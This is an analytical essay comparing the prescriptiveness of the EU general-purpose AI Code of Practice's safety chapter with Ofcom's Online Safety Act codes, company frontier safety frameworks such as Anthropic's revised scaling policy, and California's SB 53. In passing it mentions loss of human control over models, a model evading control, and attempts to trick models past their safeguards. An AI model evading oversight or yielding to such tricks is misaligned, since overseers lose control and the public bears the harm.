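# How prescriptive is the safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice?

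## The Code's safety chapter and how to judge how prescriptive it is

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models. It covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that those models in particular could cause, such as help with building a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a model.

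The chapter is hard to sum up as strict or lenient, because some passages fix a deadline to the day while others let a company decide how much risk is too much. Two months after the Code's release, the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code places extensive obligations on companies, some of which may clash with their existing compliance arrangements, but also leaves questions open and so gives them leeway. Both remarks are fair, because they fit different passages.

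### Which models, and which duties

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training as a rough marker.

A smaller group of these models counts as having systemic risk, depending on whether they have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower marker. A provider whose model crosses that line must notify the Commission but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can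 also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk. Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a company can calculate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model.

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, the definition, read literally, excludes even serious harms that a much weaker model could cause just as easily.

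Article 2 of the AI Act, reprinted with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers both inside and outside the Union. Latham & Watkins point out that open-source release does not exempt a model with systemic risk.

A provider of such a model has four duties under Article 55(1):

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
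- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and, as appropriate, to national authorities.
- It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

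The article doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or define how many days make a delay "undue". The legislators left that kind of detail to codes of practice. Under *Article 56*, the AI Office should aim for codes that cover the types of systemic risk and the measures for managing them, and that contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". The safety chapter has nothing called a key performance indicator, and most of its numbers are time limits.

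### Who wrote it and who has signed

Nine independent experts led the writing of the chapter in three working groups, each with a chair and two vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired governance. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

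Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must explain to the AI Office how it meets the Act by other means. Signing makes it simpler to show compliance, but signatories can still be fined.

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller firms such as Bria AI and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

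The figure of 21 overstates the chapter's reach because a provider whose models carry no systemic risk can sign up only to the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, and the list does not separate such companies from the rest. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to a small number of providers. The count of 180-odd organisations in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) is for a different code, on the Act's transparency rules for matters such as chatbots and deepfakes.

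### When the rules apply

The four duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The Commission can now demand information and access to models, order recalls, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). For models released before the duties took effect, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Latham & Watkins.

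The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days before enforcement began. It amended the AI Act to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring and AI inside regulated products. Those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists every date that moved, and none of them concerns general-purpose models, although news of the law left some readers with the impression that the EU had delayed the whole Act.

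The amended Article 56(6) has the Commission assess whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The 2024 text gave that task to the AI Office and the Board together. It also let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The legislators dropped that option but still allow the Commission to write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These changes don't alter the four duties or the wording of the safety chapter.

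### The ten commitments

The chapter consists of ten commitments, divided into 32 measures, and four appendices. A signatory first writes a Framework, which sets out how it will assess and mitigate systemic risk (Commitment 1). For each model, it identifies the systemic risks (2), analyses them through testing, modelling and monitoring (3), and decides whether they are acceptable, which determines whether it may go ahead (4). Commitment 5 covers safeguards on the model's behaviour, and Commitment 6 covers protection against theft or leaks of the model. Before release, the signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains the risks found and the reasons for proceeding (7). It also assigns responsibility for managing risk within the company (8), reports serious incidents (9), keeps records, and publishes summaries where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (10). The appendices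 list types and sources of risk, relax some duties for models similar to ones already judged safe, set standards for testing, and list security measures.

### What "appropriate" means

Signatories promise "appropriate" safeguards, risk tiers, monitoring and resources. Samwald and colleagues define the word in a glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go further. If companies could decide for themselves what "appropriate" meant, much of the chapter would require little of them.

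The Code also defines the other two terms. Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

The definition of best practice has a weakness. Only a handful of companies build such models, so the companies that must follow best practice are also the ones whose acceptance creates it. If they all tested poorly, poor testing could pass as best practice. The definition of the state of the art is less vulnerable to this because research outside the companies can advance it. This gives some weight to a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art,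 unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The Code explicitly requires at least the state of the art for testing, risk modelling and risk estimation.

Each signatory decides for itself what the state of the art is, because the chapter gives nobody the job of announcing it. The signatory records why it relied on a particular method and gives that record to the AI Office on request. The drafters also provide for the AI Office's guidance to shape how the text is read, so these terms may become firmer over time without any change to the chapter.

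According to the Code's glossary, items listed after "including" are a minimum, while items listed after "examples are" are suggestions. Similar-looking lists can therefore bind a company to very different degrees.

### Three questions and three grades

Prescriptiveness is easier to judge one decision at a time, by asking who names each risk, who chooses the measure against it, and who judges whether that measure is enough.

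Two existing arrangements differ greatly in who chooses the safety measures. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, makes most of the choices for online services by recommending concrete steps in its codes under the Online Safety Act. When AI companies write their own safety frameworks, they identify the risks, choose the safeguards and assess their own work.

Critics of the EU arrangement press the third question hardest. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about, for example, evaluation results. Their complaint would stand even if the chapter named every risk and safeguard, since a detailed rule is of little use if only the company knows whether it has followed it.

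The answers sort requirements into three grades. A requirement is a fixed rule when the text itself settles what a signatory must do. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework within five business days of confirming it. The company has no judgment to make about what to provide or how soon after confirmation, and the AI Office can check compliance from the dates. The company does have some control over when the five days start, because a Framework counts as confirmed once it has passed the company's own approval procedures. Another fixed rule limits that control by requiring confirmation no later than four weeks after the provider notifies the Commission about its model and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market.

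A set aim fixes the result and leaves the means to the company. Measure 5.1, for example, requires safeguards to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which covers attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or to retrain them away. The word "including" makes robustness compulsory. The measure then lists eight kinds of safeguard, such as filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users, but these are only examples, and a signatory could use none of them if something else worked. How robust is "sufficiently" robust remains open, so the company gives the first answer to the third question as well as the second.

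The last grade, justified choice, covers matters that the company decides but must explain to the regulator. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory sets its own risk tiers, the levels it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies them in its Framework. The company chooses where the tiers lie, but they must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

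Measure 4.1 therefore fixes rules about form but lets a company choose the substance, provided it justifies its choice. A single grade for the whole measure would mislead, so each decision needs its own. How prescriptive a requirement is also differs from how strict it is. A five-day deadline for sending a document is a fixed rule, but it is easy to meet. A set aim such as robustness against determined attackers may be beyond what anyone can currently achieve.

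A measure's level of detail doesn't settle how prescriptive it is either. Measure 8.1, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, is among the longest in the chapter. It sets out four kinds of responsibility, five levels of organisation and a model arrangement that companies may adopt. Yet the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, is devoted to interpreting Commitment 8, and concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure needs the most clarification.

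## How Ofcom's recommended measures work

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and "user-to-user" services, the sites and apps where people come across what others post or share. Like the AI Act, it sets out duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a later document. In the UK, however, the regulator, Ofcom, writes that document, and Parliament told it how detailed to be.

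### From the duty to a risk rating

Section 10 of the Act requires a user-to-user service to take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, manage the risks its own assessment has identified, and take illegal content down swiftly once it knows about it. Sections 20 and 21 add duties on reporting and complaints. "Proportionate" is about as open-ended as "appropriate" in the EU chapter, and a service with only the Act to follow would have to guess which steps to take.

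Section 41 requires Ofcom to prepare codes of practice, with one for terrorism, one for child sexual exploitation and abuse, and at least one for the remaining duties. Ofcom explains in *Our approach to developing Codes measures* that it merged these into one document for user-to-user services and another for search, so that providers needn't know which code a measure comes from. Separate codes deal with content harmful to children. A new or amended code goes to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the code, and it takes effect 21 days later.

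A provider must assess its service's risks before it can tell which measures apply. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2024) sorts more than 130 priority offences into 17 kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, fraud, intimate image abuse and animal cruelty. The provider rates the risk of each kind as negligible, low, medium or high, based on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It must also rate the risk of any other illegal content that could appear on the service.

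Ofcom supplies much of the material that services use to assess risk. Its Register of Risks draws on four years of evidence to examine the causes of each kind of illegal harm and its effects on people. Its Risk Profiles list the features, such as encrypted messaging, that Ofcom most strongly links to particular harms, and services must by law take the Profiles into account. Ofcom also publishes tables to help services choose between the four risk levels, with more detailed ones for child abuse images, links to such images, and grooming. A service may use its own method, but it must still assign one of the four levels to each kind of content and justify its choice.

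The assessment has to be "suitable and sufficient". A service should at least look at user complaints and the data it already holds, and if those aren't enough, it should gather more evidence, for example from product tests or independent experts. If Ofcom finds that a service has failed in this duty, it can fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

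Parliament names the offences and Ofcom groups them, but the service decides how much of a risk each one poses. Many of Ofcom's recommended measures depend on that decision.

### From the rating to the measures

Each recommended measure begins by stating which services it applies to. Ofcom recommends that every user-to-user service, however small, be able to review suspected illegal content and take it down swiftly, and have a complaints system that people can find and use. Other measures, such as performance targets and training for moderators, are only for services that are "large" (more than 7 million monthly users in the UK) or "multi-risk" (medium or high risk for at least two kinds of harm). Some concern a single harm. For instance, only large services at medium or high risk of fraud should set up a dedicated channel for expert bodies to report it.

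Section 42 of the Act refers to a schedule of principles that Ofcom must consider when it writes a code. Measures must be proportionate to the risk for each kind and size of service, which explains the size thresholds. They must also be clear, and detailed enough for providers to understand what they entail in practice.

The demand for detail is tied to the Act's safe harbour. Under section 49(1), a provider "is to be treated as complying with a relevant duty" if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. Ofcom therefore cannot argue that a service that takes every applicable measure should have done more to meet its safety duties. This only works if Ofcom and the provider can both tell whether the service has taken the measures. Ofcom says this is why it avoids "general" or "high level" wording that would leave a provider unsure what to do.

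The safe harbour protects a service only on the duties that the codes address, which don't include the duty to assess risk. A service that underestimates its risks and then follows every measure for a low-risk service can still be in breach, because its assessment was not suitable and sufficient.

A service may take alternative measures instead of following the codes, provided it records what it has done and how that meets the duty, with particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. In its *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (August 2026), Ofcom told services likely to have child users that any alternatives must "equally meet" the child safety duties. In the terms used for the EU chapter, this arrangement is a justified choice. Ofcom accepts that some providers will follow the codes for the safe harbour rather than risk non-compliance, so in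 practice the recommendations carry more weight than the word "recommendation" suggests.

### Hash matching for child abuse images

In measure ICU C9, Ofcom recommends that services use perceptual hash matching to detect previously identified child sexual abuse images. Software converts each image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known abuse images. Similar images produce similar hashes, so the software can still recognise an image after someone has resized or slightly altered it.

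Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June, sets out three ways for a service to fall under the measure. It may be at high risk of hosting such images and have more than 700,000 monthly active UK users. It may be at high risk and be a file-storage and file-sharing service, whatever its size. Or it may be a large service at medium or high risk. Applied to some invented services, the test works like this:

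| Service | Its risk rating for these images | Monthly UK users | Does ICU C9 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | High | 800,000 | Yes |
| Social network | High | 500,000 | No |
| File-sharing site | High | 500,000 | Yes |
| Social network | Medium | 800,000 | No |
| Social network | Medium | 8 million | Yes |
| Social network | Low | 8 million | No |

The two high-risk networks differ only in size, and the 700,000-user threshold falls between them. Ofcom could have set the threshold somewhat higher or lower, but a service can tell which side it is on by counting its users. The threshold does not apply to file-sharing sites, in keeping with Ofcom's policy of applying some of its most robust measures to high-risk services even when they are small. The network with 500,000 users must still moderate suspected illegal content, as every other service must.

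The content of the measure is among the most specific that Ofcom recommends. A service should check the images already on it within a reasonable time, and new ones before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. It should take its hashes from an organisation that has expertise in identifying this material, updates its database regularly and removes mistaken entries. The measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, because the Act limits the automated scanning that Ofcom may recommend.

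Even here Ofcom leaves much to the service. The software needs a setting for how close a match must be before it flags a picture. A loose setting catches more abuse images but also flags more innocent ones, which could lead the service to report an innocent user to the National Crime Agency. Ofcom gives no figure for the setting but recommends an "appropriate balance". It tells services what to take into account, such as their own level of risk and the share of false alarms, and has them review the result at least every six months and keep a written record. It also recommends that human moderators check an "appropriate proportion" of what the software flags, which the service decides.

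So Ofcom fixes the technology and the review interval but leaves some settings for the service to choose and explain in writing. It describes the codes as a whole in similar terms. It says it writes specific measures, such as hash matching, where it has clear evidence that one action works best. Where the result matters more than the method, it fixes the outcome, for example by recommending that search engines remove illegal results or rank them lower. It also writes what it calls general measures, such as the one under which a service sets its own performance targets for moderation. It is less likely to be specific when the technology is less settled.

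### What is in force

The first codes took effect in March 2025, three months after Ofcom announced more than 40 measures in *Time for tech firms to act* (2024). The June 2026 draft for user-to-user services, which was not in force when Ofcom published it, lists 44 measures. Three of them were new, one on hash matching for intimate images shared without consent and two on responding to public emergencies.

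The intimate-image measure took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services to prevent users from encountering or sharing non consensual intimate imagery*. When the government presented the measure in Parliament in June, it described a "clear legal expectation" that services would use hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent tools" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 1st June 2026*, 2026), which is strong language for a recommendation. Services in scope also had to have a written protocol for responding to emergencies in place before 2 November, according to the law firm Reed Smith's tracker, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. All 44 measures now apply, unless Ofcom dropped any between the draft and the final text.

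On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technology. According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), they would extend hash matching for child abuse images to pornographic user-to-user services and recommend it for terrorist material too. They would also recommend technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images, and bans for users who share such material. None of this can be in force before the middle of January 2027, because Parliament has 40 days to consider the codes and they take effect 21 days after issue. The headline of the government's press release of the same day, DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), describes these recommendations, which are still before Parliament, as laws that "force"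 sites to act.

### The case against the safe harbour

When Ofcom consulted on its drafts in 2023 and 2024, several civil society organisations objected that a service could count as compliant by following the codes, even if it hadn't dealt with all the risks it had found. For example, the network with 500,000 users in the table has rated itself high risk for child abuse images, but Ofcom doesn't recommend hash matching for a service of its size. If the network takes all the measures that do apply, Ofcom must treat it as meeting its section 10 duties, although one of those duties is to manage the risks in its own assessment.

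The Online Safety Act Network, one of the objectors, proposed that Ofcom add a measure recommending that every service address every risk it identifies, particularly those that come from the service's own features.

Ofcom refused to recommend a catch-all measure to deal with all risks, for reasons that come from the design of the Act. The safety duties require only proportionate steps, and Ofcom can recommend only measures whose impact it has assessed. It can't assess a measure's impact without knowing what compliance would involve. Providers also couldn't tell from a catch-all measure what they must do to be inside the safe harbour. I find this last point hard to answer, because the safe harbour exists to give providers certainty.

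Ofcom instead strengthened its governance measures. The senior board of a large service should now review each year any risk that remains after the service has taken the code's measures, and every service should name someone accountable for such risks. Ofcom also pointed out that the safe harbour doesn't prevent services from doing more. The governance changes make it harder for a company to ignore a remaining risk but don't oblige it to reduce the risk, so the objection still stands.

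Critics also argued that safe harbours discourage companies from going further than the codes. Children's charities and the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove child abuse images, feared that services would have no reason to innovate and might cut back existing protections. Airbnb similarly argued that if the codes were too prescriptive, services would follow the recommended measure to be legally safe instead of investing in something more effective. Meta wanted more than one way to qualify for the safe harbour for a given measure, and Google and the trade body techUK worried that Ofcom would penalise services for choosing alternatives.

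Ofcom replied that Parliament created the safe harbour and that Ofcom has no discretion over it. It acknowledged a tension between telling providers clearly what to do and leaving them room to innovate, and said it had let them choose their methods where it could. The critics were making a prediction, since no code was yet in force. Their prediction is plausible for a company that mainly wants to avoid penalties, but less so for one with other reasons to keep its users safe, such as keeping its advertisers.

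The Online Safety Act Network also argues that codes of this kind will struggle to keep up with technology and new harms, and the evidence for this is firmer. In December 2024 Ofcom said that it would soon consult on hash matching for intimate images and on bans for people who share child abuse material. The hash-matching measure took effect 21 months later. The bans are in the package now before Parliament, so they will have taken more than two years. Neither idea was new, as the first codes already included hash matching for a different kind of image. Ofcom says in its defence that it chose to bring a first set of measures into force quickly and add to it later, because the duties themselves could not take effect until the codes did. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation was unpersuaded and complained in *Holes not fixed* that many of the gaps it had found in the draft remained,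 notably on making services safe by design.

### How well services rate themselves

These measures depend on services rating their own risks honestly and with some care. Ofcom recommends that a network with 800,000 users scan for child abuse images if its risk is high but not if it is medium, and the network does the initial rating.

In 2025 Ofcom collected 104 records of risk assessments, and in *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), published that December, it reported "notable issues" in how providers had conducted them. According to Katten's *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a law firm's summary of the review, almost all the providers met the procedural requirements, and many of the records were of high quality. But many did not clearly show that the provider had assessed each of the 17 kinds of illegal content separately, and there was little information on whether existing safeguards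 worked. In 69 of the 104 records, the provider had not named anyone as responsible for the assessment.

Services tended to rate their own risks as low. Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) and *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, from the industry's trade body techUK, both report that no service rated itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. The foundation, which campaigns on suicide and self-harm among young people, adds that one major platform declared itself low risk for every harm it analysed. It contrasts these ratings with research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had come across suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in a single week. The research makes it hard to believe that all the ratings were right, though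 it doesn't prove that any particular one was wrong.

The Foundation also accuses Ofcom of "tacitly" endorsing most of the ratings, because the regulator asked only 11 platforms to revisit their assessments and five to reconsider their risk levels. I think this goes too far. All 11 sent in revised versions or further information, and by Katten's account Ofcom took enforcement action against two providers after the review. Then, on 1 April 2026, it sent legally binding notices to 30 providers. The notices covered 43 of the largest and riskiest services and demanded more than 70 up-to-date assessments by 31 July. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) warns that a late or insufficient response could lead to enforcement. The Foundation's claim that Ofcom prefers private discussions to public penalties is better supported.

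Ofcom had concerns about Snapchat's illegal content risk assessment. Instead of opening a formal investigation, it gave Snapchat's owner, Snap, a short period to address them. Snap submitted a new assessment on 1 December 2025, and Ofcom closed the matter after finding "significant and meaningful change", according to its *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025). Snap paid no penalty, but its revised risk ratings commit it to a broader set of safety measures.

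The file-sharing service Pixeldrain went through something similar over child abuse images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. Ofcom came across it because two services already under investigation were redirecting their users there, and found that it had not taken appropriate measures. Ofcom had already recommended perceptual hash matching, but Pixeldrain's provider reassessed the risk and installed it only after the regulator got involved.

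## The safety framework each company writes for itself

Ofcom writes safety measures for online services, but no regulator did this for the companies that train the most advanced AI models. The companies therefore wrote their own, in documents with names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". In these documents, generally called frontier safety frameworks, each company states which catastrophic risks it watches for, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

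Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to do the same. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that six companies that made the Seoul promise had published no framework. One of the six, Mistral AI, has signed the Code. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must now show a Framework to the AI Office, though not necessarily to the public.

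### If-then promises

In most frameworks, the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) explains that its own policy required it to meet a standard called ASL-3 once a model might help people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. The standard called for filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025. It deliberately left the standards for more capable models largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

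The company decides whether its model has reached the level that triggers such a promise. Even so, these promises seem to have had some effect. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported putting stronger protections on new models during 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. This evidence comes from the companies themselves, but it is still notable that three competitors took on the burden of extra safeguards when no law required them.

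### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework got 0% for a topic it never mentioned and 100% for exemplary coverage. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will".

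Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

These numbers look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. A more informative figure is 54%, the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors. Some companies have therefore already published stronger promises than most companies make. Not all of these promises may be realistic, however. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best passage came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to deliver.

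The frameworks were strongest on procedure. Ten of the 12 got at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. They were much weaker on the substance of those decisions. Nine companies scored zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. None reached 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would tolerate. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

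The study scored documents, so it doesn't measure what companies do in practice. A company with careful habits and a short framework would score badly. A company can also do less than its framework requires. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the research, and both new versions were vaguer in places. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to something it "may" do. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by whether a model could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. The later version only mentions "substantially accelerating" progress.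 It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Both companies may have had good reasons, but neither published a list of changes explaining them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared the Code's measures with company practice in a series of tables. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Code bases the decision to go ahead on whether the risks are acceptable, which adds little to the procedures most companies had already written down. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) picks out two requirements that go further. Signatories must always assess the four specified systemic risks, and they must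 run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Google DeepMind covered all four risks, and almost all scored zero on open-ended searching.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that language.

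Anthropic says the old approach failed in part because its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

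Anthropic also argues that it can't meet the most demanding standards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but it saw US policy shift towards competitiveness and growth instead. It could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the purpose of the policy.

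The reason that drew the most attention was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument was that if Anthropic paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

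The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, which sets out what it calls public goals, not hard commitments. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why the company is continuing.

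Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, is more mixed. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report that admits to danger will attract less scrutiny than a broken pledge. They also expect some competitors to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Outside review of Risk Reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

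Yet Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't honour, and they point out that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. They also note that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection.

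The escape clause makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking a firm promise. But it also counts against self-assessment, because many people had relied on a pledge that was never as firm as it looked, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Anthropic could also make the change without outside approval. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

### California's law on companies' own frameworks

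California requires some AI developers to have a safety framework but lets them decide most of its content. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026 (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework requirement applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

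Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

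Within that definition, the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

Voluntary frameworks carry no such penalty. Under SB 53, the more precisely a company writes its framework, the more ways it creates to break the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise keeping the text general. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety that would stop a company from following that advice. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

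When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic welcomed it for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments, but the law still lets them do so openly. Had it applied to the pause pledge, Anthropic could have dropped the pledge by publishing the new text and its reasons, which it did anyway. The law didn't apply because the pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic kept as a voluntary document. In December 2025 it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements.

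### What Commitment 1 requires

The EU chapter also has each company write its own Framework, but it settles much more of the table of contents. Under Measure 1.1 the Framework must be state-of-the-art and describe, at a high level, how the company will carry out the rest of the chapter. It must also cover the following points:

| The Framework must contain | The company decides |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, with reasons | When they occur, for example after a set time or amount of training compute |
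| Criteria for accepting risk, including risk tiers, with reasons | Where the tiers lie |
| A high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier | Which safeguards, and in how much detail |
| For each risk with tiers, an estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | The estimate, which may be a range or a set of probabilities |
| Whether outside bodies, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead, and how | Whether they have any influence |
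| Who is responsible for assessing and mitigating risk | How to divide the work, within Commitment 8 |
| How the company updates and confirms the Framework | The approval procedure |

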